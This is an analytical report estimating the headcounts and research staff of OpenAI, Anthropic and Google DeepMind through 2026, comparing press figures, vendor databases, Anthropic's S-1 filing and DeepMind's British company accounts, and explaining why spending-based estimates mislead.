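On 21 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Tetley (2026), summarising the report for Bloomberg, attributes it to two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Reuters, in a version carried by Republic World as *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), said that it could not immediately verify the report and that OpenAI did not immediately respond. Most of the roughly 3,500 new staff were to work in product development,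 engineering, research and sales, but the published accounts don't give a figure for each area.

OpenAI's plan to nearly double its staff to 8,000 in nine months would require almost exactly the same pace of growth as it had sustained since November 2023, about 2.1× a year.

It is unclear how far OpenAI had got with its hiring plan by late 2026. There seems to be no later headcount from the company or from journalists with sources inside it. The 4,500 on Palazzolo's organisation chart in July is so close to the March figure that it is probably the same number. TrueUp, a jobs database, gave 7,000 at about the same time. If OpenAI had been adding people evenly since March, it would have had about 5,900 by then. TrueUp's figure could reflect very fast hiring, but it seems more likely to be another high vendor estimate.

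OpenAI's prospectus should eventually settle how many research staff the company has. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a share sale, so outsiders can't read the prospectus yet. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, finance chief Sarah Friar told employees on 20 August that OpenAI was aiming to list by 2027.

Until then, the plan gives a rough range. OpenAI would have had about 7,700 employees in early December 2026 if it had kept to schedule, and about 6,100 if it had managed only half of the planned growth. Vacancies suggest that it was still hiring in the summer. The job-postings study by Denain and Hutcheson implies around 700 openings in March, TrueUp listed 728 in July, and FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks the company's careers page, counted 749 on 21 August.

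The confidence column below refers to how closely each number is likely to match OpenAI's permanent staff on the date given.

| As-of date | Headcount | Source type | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, whole year | 52 | Tax form | High as a yearly count, too high for any one day |
| 2018, whole year | 113 | Tax form | High as a yearly count, too high for any one day |
| March 2019 | About 100 | Company statement | High, but rounded |
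| August 2022 | About 290 | Calculated from an employee's post | Medium |
| February 2023 | 375 | Press, from insiders | Medium to high |
| November 2023 | 770 | Press, in more than one context | High |
| 2025, date unclear | About 3,000 | Press | Medium |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Press, from two unnamed people | Medium |
| July 2026 | About 4,500 | Organisation chart | Low, probably out of date |
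| July 2026 | 7,000 | Commercial database | Low |
| Early December 2026 | 6,100–7,700 | Projection from the hiring plan | Low |
| End of 2026 | About 8,000 | Reported plan | A target, not a count |

None of the figures after 2019 comes from a document that OpenAI is legally liable for. Epoch AI notes that companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal incentives not to, and that journalism is an imperfect check. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* now carries a warning, added by its author in March 2026, that many of its claims no longer hold and that OpenAI and its leadership have a strong tendency to mislead. A wrong headcount from an insider may therefore be deliberate rather than a rounding error, although OpenAI has no obvious reason to understate its size.

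### The higher figures from data vendors

Most market-research figures for OpenAI roughly agreed with press figures until the end of 2023. Since then, the press figures have been about half as large as the market-research ones.

Mortensen (2024), in *How Many People Work at OpenAI?*, gives 3,531 employees for September 2024, compares this with the press figure of 770 for November 2023, and describes the difference as rapid expansion. If both numbers were right, OpenAI would have grown 4.6× in ten months, or more than 6× a year. Steady growth between the press figures for November 2023 and March 2026 would put OpenAI at only about 1,450 employees in September 2024. It is more likely that Mortensen's two numbers come from different kinds of source and that much of the apparent growth results from combining them in one series.

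The vendors don't agree with each other either. In the summer of 2025 Clay counted 5,527 OpenAI employees and LinkedIn listed 6,500, but Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) gave only 2,659. That total is close to the press figure, but the match is weak evidence because the same page places 5,012 employees in New York, more than its total for the whole company. It also gives the past year's growth as 7.2% in one place and more than a third in another. Revelio Labs reports yearly growth of 14% up to December 2025 for the part of OpenAI that it lists as "OpenAI OpCo", while press figures suggest that the company was doubling in size.

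Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has cautioned against the higher numbers and is the only named insider known to have commented on the dispute. He isn't responsible for personnel records, but someone who works at a company should be able to tell whether it has 3,000 employees or 7,000, so his caution deserves more weight than a vendor's estimate based on an unpublished method.

The hiring plan also supports the headcount in the press reports. A company with 7,000 employees would not describe growing to 8,000 as nearly doubling. Revelio Labs' June 2026 figure of 10,021 for the OpenAI Foundation was already about 25% above the December target. The evidence is weaker because the starting figure and the target came from the same two people. Still, both figures would have to be badly wrong for the vendors to be right.

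Several things could produce the gap:

- Former employees with outdated profiles can't account for most of it, because OpenAI had fewer than 800 staff until late 2023 and hasn't had time to lose thousands of people. In August 2025 LinkedIn listed about 3,600 more people than the roughly 2,900 that steady growth between press figures would imply. If 15% of staff left each year, only about 400 people would have left between late 2023 and then.
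- Contractors may account for more of it, especially people who write or grade training data through another firm. Press figures normally leave them out.
- People with little or no connection to OpenAI may name it as their employer. ChatGPT made the company famous from late 2022, which would help to explain why the vendors' numbers pulled away when they did.
- Press figures may be out of date. At OpenAI's rate of growth, though, a figure would have to be nearly a year old to be too low by half, and it is hard to see why insiders would repeatedly give journalists numbers that old.

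Contractors and false or loosely worded profiles seem the likeliest main causes. A hand check of a few hundred profiles could test this.

### What OpenAI has said about its research staff

OpenAI has published far less about how many of its employees do research. Its early tax forms give job titles for a few well-paid people, but the titles became less informative. For example, John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, appears in ProPublica's data as a "Senior Researcher" from 2016 to 2018 and as "Technical Staff" in 2019.

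In its March 2019 statement, OpenAI assigned its roughly 100 people to capabilities, safety and policy. It also said that it was focusing exclusively on new AI technologies, not commercial products. Read literally, that would make nearly everyone a researcher or a policy specialist, but some staff must have done administrative work. The 2018 tax form offers a way to estimate how many. According to Siviq's data, OpenAI charged 78% of its wages to its programme and 22% to management, and split rent, travel and equipment in exactly the same proportion. A uniform split like that often follows headcount. If it did here, about 89 of the 113 people on the form worked on the programme, which included policy and education as well as research.

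*Common misconceptions about OpenAI* gives the most detailed breakdown, with about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and 15 on policy in August 2022. Policy researchers mostly don't develop or test models, so research staff as defined here numbered about 130, or 45% of the company.

In late November 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave an interview to the podcast Core Memory, which published it on 1 December as *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He said that he and Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 research projects every month or two, and that clear priorities matter "for a company of 500 people". Chen answered "Yeah" when the interviewer asked whether these 500 were the heart of the research team in an organisation of thousands.

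Chen's 500 is the best public figure for OpenAI's research staff, but it is a round number mentioned in passing, and he did not say who was in it. Later in the interview he objected to ranking research scientists above engineers, and gave faster low-level code as an example of work that matters when building a big model. His figure may therefore include infrastructure engineers whom a stricter count would leave out. It may also leave out people who train models inside product teams, such as anyone hired for the connectors job described earlier.

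Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety there, The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports. The teams he listed work on guardrails and evaluations, OpenAI's preparedness framework, alignment, the written specification of how models should behave, and investigations. Those who test models would count as research staff, but an investigator looking into misuse probably wouldn't. The 200 therefore can't be compared directly with the 30 alignment researchers of 2022 to measure growth in safety research. It is also unknown how many of the 200 are among Chen's 500. If none of them were and all did research, the combined total would be 700.

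| Date | Wording | Headcount at the time | Share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | "around 100 people" in capabilities, safety and policy | About 100 | Nearly all, if read literally |
| August 2022 | Researchers are "around half the organization" | About 290 | 45% without policy research |
| November 2025 | "a company of 500 people", meaning the core research team | 3,000–4,500 | 11–17% |
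| May 2026 | About 200 people work on safety | At least 4,500 | At most about 4%, safety only |

Other published numbers are less useful. Longterm Wiki records a claim that OpenAI had 650 safety researchers in December 2025, but its automated check found that the cited source gave no such figure and stated that the size of the safety team was not disclosed. The 650 is also more than three times Kolter's total for all safety staff. ETO lists about 171 "AI workers" at OpenAI, a category that covers anyone with a high probability of working with AI. A count that broad should be well above the number of researchers, but it is only about a third of Chen's 500, so it must be old or incomplete.

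Between August 2022 and November 2025, OpenAI's headcount grew about twelvefold, from 290 to around 3,500 (the latter figure again assumes steady growth between press reports). Its stated research staff grew less than fourfold, from about 130 to 500. This is the clearest evidence against the constant-share assumption at OpenAI. Chen and the 2022 post may have defined research differently, but if research had kept its 45% share, OpenAI would have had nearly 1,600 research staff by November 2025, and Chen's figure would have left out about two-thirds of them.

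### What the hiring plan would do to the research share

The plan to reach 8,000 employees would probably dilute the research share further. In early March 2026 research made up 7% of OpenAI's openings. Suppose that it also makes up 7% of the 3,500 people the company planned to add. That is 245 new research staff, and the new research share is:

(research staff in March + 245) ÷ 8,000

The answer depends on how many research staff OpenAI had in March, which it has not disclosed. The starting shares of 20% and 40% are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range of definitions. The lowest row in the table instead uses Chen's figure of 500, on the assumption that the research team had not grown since November.

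| Starting share | Research staff in March | Research staff at 8,000 | New share | Growth in research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (assumed) | 1,800 | 2,045 | 26% | 1.14× |
| 20% (assumed) | 900 | 1,145 | 14% | 1.27× |
| 11% (Chen's 500) | 500 | 745 | 9% | 1.49× |

Headcount would grow 1.78× in every row, faster than research staff, so assuming a constant research share would overstate the growth of research staff in each case. The error is largest where research starts with the largest share, so dilution is a bigger concern for analysts who define research broadly than for those who define it narrowly.

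Staff turnover would dilute the research share slightly faster. The planned increase is net, so OpenAI also has to replace anyone who leaves. If a tenth of both the research staff and the other staff employed in March left by the end of the year, and researchers still made up 7% of all new hires, a 20% research share would fall to 13.6% instead of 14.3%.

The 7% matters more, and it is based on job openings rather than hires. It also depends on how the openings are sorted. TrueUp put 73 of its 728 openings, or 10%, under artificial intelligence. If 10% of new staff worked in research, a starting share of 20% would fall to about 16%.

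The larger uncertainty is how many people OpenAI hires through each listing. Of the ten openings that FirstIn listed as having been up longest in August 2026, three had research titles, a far higher share than 7%. One, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and another, for an alignment researcher, for two years. FirstIn suggests that a job stays open for months because the hiring standard is high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts an offer. In that case research may supply less than 7% of the new staff. But large companies also leave a general listing up and hire through it repeatedly. If each research listing led to three times as many hires as other listings, research would make up about 18% of new staff, and a starting share of 20% would hardly fall.

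## Anthropic: press estimates and the 2026 prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, unlike OpenAI's, is already public. It reports a headcount of about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, so earlier outside estimates can be checked against it.

### Estimates before the filing

The earliest usable figures, from The Information, are 85 for the start of 2023 and 300 for late that year. Pasricha reported them in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* after preparing an organisation chart of Anthropic, so they are original reporting rather than copies from a database. Figures of the same quality are hard to find for the next two years, and analysts have mostly had to rely on vendors.

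Revelio Labs put Anthropic's headcount at 729 at the end of 2023 and 4,747 in June 2026. Working backwards from the later figure with Revelio's own growth numbers gives 1,341 employees at the end of 2024 and 3,134 at the end of 2025. In August 2025, Schons and colleagues found about 2,000 people on LinkedIn who named Anthropic as their employer.

Two rounder figures circulated in 2026. One, about 4,000 for January, is attributed to the database Tracxn, but its original source can't be traced and it is unclear how Tracxn would have arrived at it. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a page on a news-digest site, gives the other, "roughly 5,000", and contrasts it with the roughly 32,000 people Google employed when its revenue was about the same as Anthropic's. The page is undated, but it describes the draft prospectus that Anthropic submitted confidentially around 1 June 2026 as still confidential,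 so it must date from between then and late October. The origin of the 5,000 figure is also unclear, but it can't have been a published filing because none existed at the time.

| As-of date | Headcount | Source | First source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha | Own reporting |
| Late 2023 | 300 | Pasricha | Own reporting |
| End of 2023 | 729 | Revelio Labs | Vendor's own estimate |
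| End of 2024 | 1,341 | Revelio Labs | Calculated from its growth figures |
| August 2025 | 2,000 | Schons and colleagues | LinkedIn |
| End of 2025 | 3,134 | Revelio Labs | Calculated from its growth figures |
| January 2026 | About 4,000 | Tracxn | Untraced |
| June 2026 | 4,747 | Revelio Labs | Vendor's own estimate |
| June to October 2026 | About 5,000 | Mentat | Untraced |

### The prospectus and its amendments

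The prospectus exists in several versions. The first public one, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October and did not include full accounts for the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too short to prepare them to the standard of an S-1 and expected them in the next amendment. Anthropic added them on 2 November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It has since amended the filing at least as far as *S-1/A-3*, so anyone who takes a number from the prospectus should note the version as well as the as-of date.

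The staff numbers have reached the public mainly through the press. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing gives about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026 and roughly 940 at the end of 2024. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), which retells a Business Insider story in Chinese, also gives the 5,300 figure. The 940 has less support. IT之家 reports only that the workforce grew fivefold over the same period, which taken literally would mean 1,060 employees at the end of 2024, but "fivefold" is probably a rounding of 5.6.

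The reports that give the headcount do not break it down by function or specify whether it includes interns or part-time staff. The figure probably covers the whole company, since a prospectus normally combines a parent company with its subsidiaries.

The reports also give several expense totals:

| Expense | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | $1.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
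| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion | $18.81 billion |
| Research and development | $9.74 billion | – | – |

The personnel figures are from EconoTimes and IT之家, the compute figures are from EconoTimes and Sacra, and the research and development figure is from a chart in the trade publication R&D World. Adding the rows together would double-count some spending, because research and development includes part of the spending on both personnel and compute.

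### How close the estimates were

With only two headcounts from the filing, most of the comparison requires an assumption about what happened between them. Headcount rose from 940 to 5,300, or 5.64 times, in 21 months. If growth was steady, headcount on any date in between was:

headcount = 940 × 5.64^(months since December 2024 ÷ 21)

That is growth of about 2.7× a year, a little below the tripling in Anthropic's own workforce study.

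EconoTimes also reports revenue per employee, which provides a check on the assumption. The figure was $6.6 million for the twelve months to September 2026. Sacra's revenue numbers for those months total $35.3 billion, which divided by 5,300 employees is about $6.66 million, so the ratio must use headcount at the end of the period, not the average. For the twelve months to September 2025, the ratio was $1.4 million. Anthropic's revenue was $2.55 billion in the first nine months of 2025. These reports don't give its revenue for the last quarter of 2024, but because the company was growing so fast, it was presumably less than $0.58 billion, the quarterly average for the first half of 2025. Revenue for the twelve months was therefore between $2.55 billion and $3.13 billion. Allowing for rounding in the ratio, Anthropic had roughly 1,700 to 2,300 employees at the end of September 2025. The steady-growth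 formula gives about 1,970, near the middle of that range.

| Estimate | As-of date | Estimated headcount | Headcount from the filing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | End of 2024 | 1,341 | 940 | 43% high |
| LinkedIn | August 2025 | 2,000 | About 1,750 (steady growth) | 14% high |
| Revelio Labs | End of 2025 | 3,134 | About 2,500 (steady growth) | 25% high |
| Tracxn | January 2026 | 4,000 | 2,500–2,750 (steady growth) | 45–60% high |
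| Mentat | June 2026, at the earliest | 5,000 | About 3,800 (steady growth) | 30% high, or less if later |
| Revelio Labs | End of June 2026 | 4,747 | About 4,150 (steady growth) | 14% high |

The table omits the two figures for late 2023 because the headcounts reported from the filing start a year later. Those headcounts still make Pasricha's 300 much more plausible than Revelio Labs' 729. If 300 was right, Anthropic grew about 3.1× in 2024, which fits between 3.5× in 2023 and 2.7× a year afterwards. If 729 was right, Anthropic grew by only 29% in 2024, although it otherwise roughly tripled every year.

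Every estimate in the table is too high. Old data would have made them too low, so it can't explain the errors. Tracxn's January figure of 4,000 is the clearest case, since Anthropic did not reach 4,000 until about the middle of June if it grew steadily. Unless somebody attached the wrong date to a later number, Tracxn's count must have included people who were not employees. Contractors and false profiles are the obvious candidates, as at OpenAI.

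Mentat's figure of 5,000 may instead reflect a different date. The page is undated, and Anthropic would have had about 5,000 employees in early September, so the figure could be 30% too high or almost exactly right, depending on when the page was written.

Revelio Labs overcounted Anthropic's staff by about 430 people compared with the press figure for 2023 and by about 400 compared with the filing for 2024. Compared with the steady-growth path, it overcounted by about 600 both at the end of 2025 and in June 2026. Because the excess stayed at a few hundred people while the company grew more than tenfold, the database's percentage error shrank, but it greatly understated growth. Between the end of 2023 and June 2026, Anthropic grew 6.5× according to Revelio Labs and nearly 14× according to the press and the filing. Subtracting 500 people would therefore correct these numbers better than dividing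 by a fixed factor. This correction wouldn't work for OpenAI, where the gap between Revelio Labs and the press widened from about 2,000 people to about 5,500.

In August 2025, LinkedIn's count was perhaps 14% too high for Anthropic, but more than twice the likely headcount for OpenAI. This fits the idea that many of OpenAI's surplus profiles belong to people attracted by ChatGPT's fame, since Claude was much less well known at the time. The filing confirms that vendors' numbers tend to be too high, but it can't settle the argument about OpenAI's headcount, because the error at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 was far smaller than the factor of two that the press figures imply at OpenAI.

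The conclusions about mid-2026 are the least certain, because hiring may have slowed over the summer. Personnel expense in the third quarter was only 8% above the quarterly average for the first half, whereas steady growth would have made the average workforce more than 40% larger. If Anthropic did most of the year's hiring before July, Revelio Labs' estimate of 4,747 may have been about right. But one-off costs could also have inflated personnel expense in the first half. Sacra mentions a February offer that let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, and such sales can add to pay expenses and payroll taxes.

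The filing's headcount is also becoming outdated. If Anthropic kept growing 2.7× a year after September, it had about 6,300 employees by early December 2026.

### The $100,000-a-month employee

On 3 November several outlets reported that each Anthropic employee cost the company more than $100,000 a month. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives the average as $106,920. The calculation takes personnel expense for the third quarter and divides it by headcount and by three months:

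$1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 ÷ 3 ≈ $106,900

Run backwards, Kabir's average gives the headcount behind it:

$1.7 billion ÷ (3 × $106,920) ≈ 5,300

IT之家 reports slightly more than $322,000 per employee for the quarter, which also implies 5,300 employees if the unrounded expense was about $1.71 billion. The stories all use the headcount from the filing, so they are not separate evidence about Anthropic's size.

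The 5,300 is the headcount on the last day of the quarter, and Anthropic had fewer employees in July and August. If headcount grew steadily, the average for the quarter was about 4,700, which raises the cost per employee to about $120,000 a month. Using the October version of the filing, dividing personnel expense for the first half of 2026 by the September headcount gives about $99,000 a month. This is close to the press figure only by coincidence, because the company was much smaller in the first half and its true average cost per employee was considerably higher.

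According to IT之家, $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion expense was stock compensation, an accounting charge for shares that employees receive as part of their pay. The remaining $600 million, about $38,000 per employee per month, covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and the company's payroll taxes. Hale (2026) therefore mislabels most of the expense by calling it wages in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

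Stock compensation can distort estimates of headcount based on spending on staff. An outsider who knew only the $1.7 billion and guessed that an employee costs $500,000 a year, or $125,000 a quarter, would estimate 13,600 employees. Using only the $600 million that wasn't stock would give 4,800, which is close to the average for the quarter. The $500,000 guess happens to be a good one here, but stock compensation would be a poor basis for the estimate with any guess, because it depends on how highly the company values its shares when it grants them.

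Growth in personnel expense is an equally poor guide to growth in staff. EconoTimes reports that the expense rose 486%, to 5.9 times its earlier level, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic attributed increases of $1.9 billion in stock compensation and $510 million in cash pay to headcount growth. But if the workforce grew steadily between the two headcounts, it became only about 2.7 times as large, so the average cost of an employee must have more than doubled. A study that measured research labour by personnel spending would have counted that rise in pay as extra researchers.

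### Why research and development is not a staff count

Anthropic's research and development spending is a poor basis for estimating its research staff, even though it seems to exclude salespeople and lawyers. It came to $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than three times what the company spent on all its personnel. Dividing it by the average cost of an employee would therefore give more than three times as many people in research and development as the company had in total.

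Even if every employee had worked in research and development, pay would have accounted for only $3.15 billion of the $9.74 billion. At least two-thirds of the total therefore went to other expenses, most of which must have been computing. R&D World's chart puts Anthropic's spending above that of Merck, Eli Lilly, Pfizer and several other drug companies, which employ many times as many people. Anthropic's spending on chips, like drug companies' spending on clinical trials, doesn't show how many researchers there are.

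An analyst also can't subtract compute costs from research and development spending and treat the rest as pay. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, some of it to serve customers and some to develop models, but the press reports don't give the split. If all of it had gone to research and development, only $0.8 billion would have been left for pay, about a quarter of the company's $3.15 billion personnel expense. If less of it did, research and development pay could have been as high as the full $3.15 billion. Research and development staff could therefore account for anywhere from a quarter of the payroll to all of it, and other costs, such as buying training data, could push the lower end down further.

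Spending on computing also grows at a different rate from headcount. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You compares spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with $433 million in all of 2023. Headcount grew about 2.7× a year from the end of 2024, so research and development expense would probably have grown faster than the staff even if Anthropic had kept pay and the mix of jobs the same.

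Some of that computing now does work that employees might otherwise have done. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, highlights a disclosure in the October filing about Anthropic's own use of Claude. At list prices, the value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and in April it overtook monthly personnel expense excluding stock compensation. As Neely points out, Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own model, so the real cost was presumably lower. But when a research team runs more copies of Claude, the computing cost is normally counted as research and development expense, which then rises even if the team hires nobody.

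Even the pay included in research and development expense covers product engineers as well as researchers, and often designers and product managers. American accounting rules allow this expense to include the cost of designing, building and testing new products and significant improvements to existing ones. At Anthropic, the pay of an engineer who builds a new feature for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, would probably be included, although the job involves using a finished model. Companies also commonly allocate a share of rent and other overheads to each department.

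### How many of the 5,300 do research

The filing does not break down staff by type, so the best evidence on the mix is still Anthropic's workforce study, in which technical teams made up 56% of employees. If that share held on 30 September, Anthropic had about 2,970 technical staff. This is a reasonable upper limit for research staff, though a few people who test models for dangerous knowledge may work outside the technical teams.

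Estimating the number of research staff from total headcount requires a guess at the research share. In the earlier illustration, hiring diluted that share from 30% to 18%, which would mean about 950 research staff out of 5,300. If the share had stayed at 30%, there would be about 1,600. The prospectus makes the headcount much firmer, but the 30% is still invented, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have publicly given a figure comparable to Mark Chen's remark about a research team of 500 at OpenAI.

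Press reports sometimes give the size of individual teams. Sacra cites a November 2026 report by The Information that Anthropic's custom-chip team had 15 people. They are hardware engineers, so they probably count as technical staff but not as research staff, and an analyst would need hundreds of reports on teams of that size to account for 5,300 employees. Anthropic's future annual reports could provide a fuller breakdown. Listed American companies normally give their headcount once a year, and some divide it by function, but those that do are likely to use the heading "research and development".

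## Google DeepMind: British company accounts and a merger

Google DeepMind is a division of Google and sells no shares of its own, so it has no prospectus. The closest substitute is the set of accounts filed each year by DeepMind Technologies Limited, the London company that Google bought in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The British accounts cover only part of the merged division.

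### What the accounts disclose

The accounts give the cost of staff but not the number. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, found no average number of employees in any of the accounts from 2019 to 2024. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, directly employ the entire workforce and charge DeepMind Technologies for it, which may explain the omission. These charges made up all £1,011.9 million of its staff costs that year, so the company seems to have no employees of its own in the legal sense.

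| Year | Staff and related costs | Headcount reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £104.8 million | Over 350 in December |
| 2017 | £200 million | Over 700 in December |
| 2018 | £398 million | – |
| 2019 | £468 million | About 1,000, when the accounts came out |
| 2021 | £969.4 million | Over 1,000 |
| 2022 | £594.5 million | 1,567 |
| 2023 | £826.2 million | – |
| 2024 | £1,011.9 million | – |

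The costs cover more than pay. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* lists travel, office hardware and software under the same heading, and says these costs presumably also include shares given to staff. eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* says pay basically doubled every year up to 2018. The total did, but headcount also roughly doubled in 2017, so the average cost per employee can't have changed much that year.

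The company had no branches outside the United Kingdom, so most of the people these costs cover presumably work there. Researchers in California would normally be employed by other Google companies. However, the accounts don't list staff locations, and a recharge could include people abroad who worked on the company's projects. FutureSearch estimates the British staff at 1,000 to 2,000, which would be 18% to 36% of the division's 5,600 people in early 2025.

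Other totals in the accounts are worse guides to staff numbers. Turnover is what other Alphabet companies pay DeepMind Technologies for research, including a profit margin. According to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, turnover more than tripled in 2020, from £265.5 million to £826.2 million, while the reported headcount stayed just above 1,000. In 2024 turnover fell by £202 million and administration expenses by £277 million, although staff costs rose by £186 million.

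The figures are also old by the time they appear. Companies House, the official British company registrar, lists 30 September 2025 as the deadline for the 2024 accounts, nine months after the year ended (*Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*).

### Dividing the cost by an average

An analyst who has only the staff costs can estimate headcount by assuming an average cost per person:

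headcount = staff costs ÷ average cost per person

Business Insider's *DeepMind's financials hint just how much tech giants are willing to spend* (2017) divided the £104.8 million for 2016 by an assumed 600 employees to get an average cost of about £175,000 each. But 600 was the top of a range believed to apply in October 2017, when the article came out. A job listing from December 2016, which Business Insider reported later, gave a headcount of just over 350. With 350 employees, the average is about £299,000, so using a 2017 headcount with a 2016 cost understated the average by over 40%.

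City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* cites a higher average, an eFinancialCareers estimate of about £478,000 per head. Dividing the £468 million for 2019 by this average gives 979 people, close to the "around 1,000" in The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because eFinancialCareers probably calculated its average by dividing an earlier year's costs by a headcount.

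For 2024, the choice of average makes a large difference:

| Assumed average cost | Implied headcount in 2024 |
|---|---|
| £300,000 | 3,370 |
| £400,000 | 2,530 |
| £478,000 | 2,120 |
| £600,000 | 1,690 |
| £800,000 | 1,260 |
| £1,000,000 | 1,010 |

Doubling the assumed average cost per person halves the estimated headcount. Past averages don't narrow the range much. Dividing costs by reported headcounts gives about £299,000 per person for 2016, £468,000 for 2019 and £379,000 for 2022. Using those averages for 2024 gives estimates from 2,160 to 3,380 people, all above FutureSearch's upper limit of 2,000 for Britain. One possible reason is that the reported headcounts were worldwide but the British costs left out staff abroad, which would make the averages too low and the 2024 estimates too high.

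Assuming a constant average cost per employee doesn't produce reliable growth rates either. At £478,000 per person, DeepMind would have had about 2,030 staff in 2021 and 1,240 in 2022, a loss of nearly 800 people. The Decoder's *DeepMind's 2022 financials reveal 39% cut in staff costs, 40% profit decrease* reports the fall in costs as a cut by DeepMind. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) attributes the fall in expenses to lower staff costs, "including stock based compensation", and the reported headcounts show no sign of departures on that scale. Headcount probably rose in 2022 while the average cost per employee fell sharply.

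The same problem affects studies that use the accounts to measure pay. Whitfill and Wu divided DeepMind's staff costs by headcounts from PitchBook, so a fall in share-based pay in 2022 would appear in their data as a large pay cut. Their model estimates how far laboratories substitute computing power for labour as the relative price of the two changes, so a wage that halves for accounting reasons could cause a serious error in the estimate.

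### The merger with Google Brain

The best available count of DeepMind's staff before the merger is 1,567 for 2022, from SignHouse's *DeepMind Revenue and Growth Statistics (2024)* (2024). The source is weak because it credits PitchBook and several news outlets as a group, but the number fits between the count of about 1,000 in 2020 and later counts. Google doesn't seem to have published a headcount for Google Brain.

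The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025), an organisation chart last updated on 18 March 2025, lists around 5,600 employees for the combined unit, "up from 2,500 two years ago". Two years earlier was March 2023, a month before the merger, so the 2,500 could be DeepMind alone or the two units together. The two together seems more likely, since DeepMind alone would have had to grow by 60% in about a year to reach 2,500.

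If 2,500 is the combined figure, subtracting DeepMind's 2022 count of 1,567 leaves about 930 people for Google Brain. That is probably a little high, because DeepMind would have hired more people before the merger. If DeepMind had already reached the 1,917 that Revelio Labs gives for 2023, Brain would have had only about 580.

A series that uses DeepMind before April 2023 and Google DeepMind afterwards jumps from 1,567 to 2,500, or 1.6×, even if nobody was hired. The people from Google Brain were already doing AI research at Google and simply enter the count when the organisation chart changes. To repair the series, an analyst adds Brain's staff to DeepMind's for the years before the merger:

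| Date | DeepMind, then Google DeepMind | Both units throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,567 | About 2,500 (1,567 + 930) |
| After the merger in 2023 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| March 2025 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Growth over the whole period | 3.6× | 2.2× |

The flat stretch across the merger in the right-hand column is an assumption. Brain's 930 is the combined total minus DeepMind's 2022 headcount, so the repaired series can't show any growth there. If Brain had 580 people in 2022, the two units together had about 2,150, and their headcount grew about 1.16× up to the merger. An analyst who trusts neither number for Brain can calculate growth separately before and after April 2023 and give no figure for growth across the merger.

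If 2,500 was DeepMind alone, The Information's comparison covers two different groups, because only the 5,600 includes people from Brain. If Brain had 1,000 people, for example, the two units together would have grown from 3,500 to 5,600 in two years, which is 1.6× instead of 2.2×.

MokaHR, a recruitment-software vendor, writes on its blog that Google DeepMind grew from roughly 1,567 employees in 2022 to around 8,000 by early 2026. That is growth by a factor of 5.1, but it doesn't account for the merger with Brain. Adding 930 people from Brain to the starting figure reduces the factor to 3.2.

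DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) records that the merger with Google Brain had no impact on the British company's operations, so its staff costs show no jump from Brain staff joining. Staff costs rose by 39% in 2023, but this only partly reversed the previous year's fall. Dividing the 2023 staff costs of £826.2 million by the merged unit's 2,500 people would give an average of £330,000, which is too low if other companies paid most former Brain staff.

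### Teams that moved later

Google has continued to move teams into Google DeepMind. It transferred the team behind the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, in October 2024 and the team behind AI Studio, a tool for outside developers, in early 2025. Google did not publish a headcount for either transfer.

These moves need the same correction as the merger, which is to add each team's headcount before the move to the earlier total. The table shows how much the growth rate depends on that headcount, assuming the combined unit had 2,500 people in March 2023 and 5,600 two years later.

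| Staff transferred in (assumed) | Comparable starting headcount | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 1.50× a year |
| 500 | 3,000 | 1.37× a year |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 1.26× a year |
| 1,500 | 4,000 | 1.18× a year |

A thousand transferred employees would account for nearly half of the apparent annual growth. Such transfers could explain much of the growth usually estimated for DeepMind, about 1.4× a year.

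People can also leave DeepMind's headcount without leaving Google. In 2019 Google took over DeepMind's health business, including its contracts with Britain's National Health Service. Anyone who moved with it would appear as a departure in an uncorrected headcount series.

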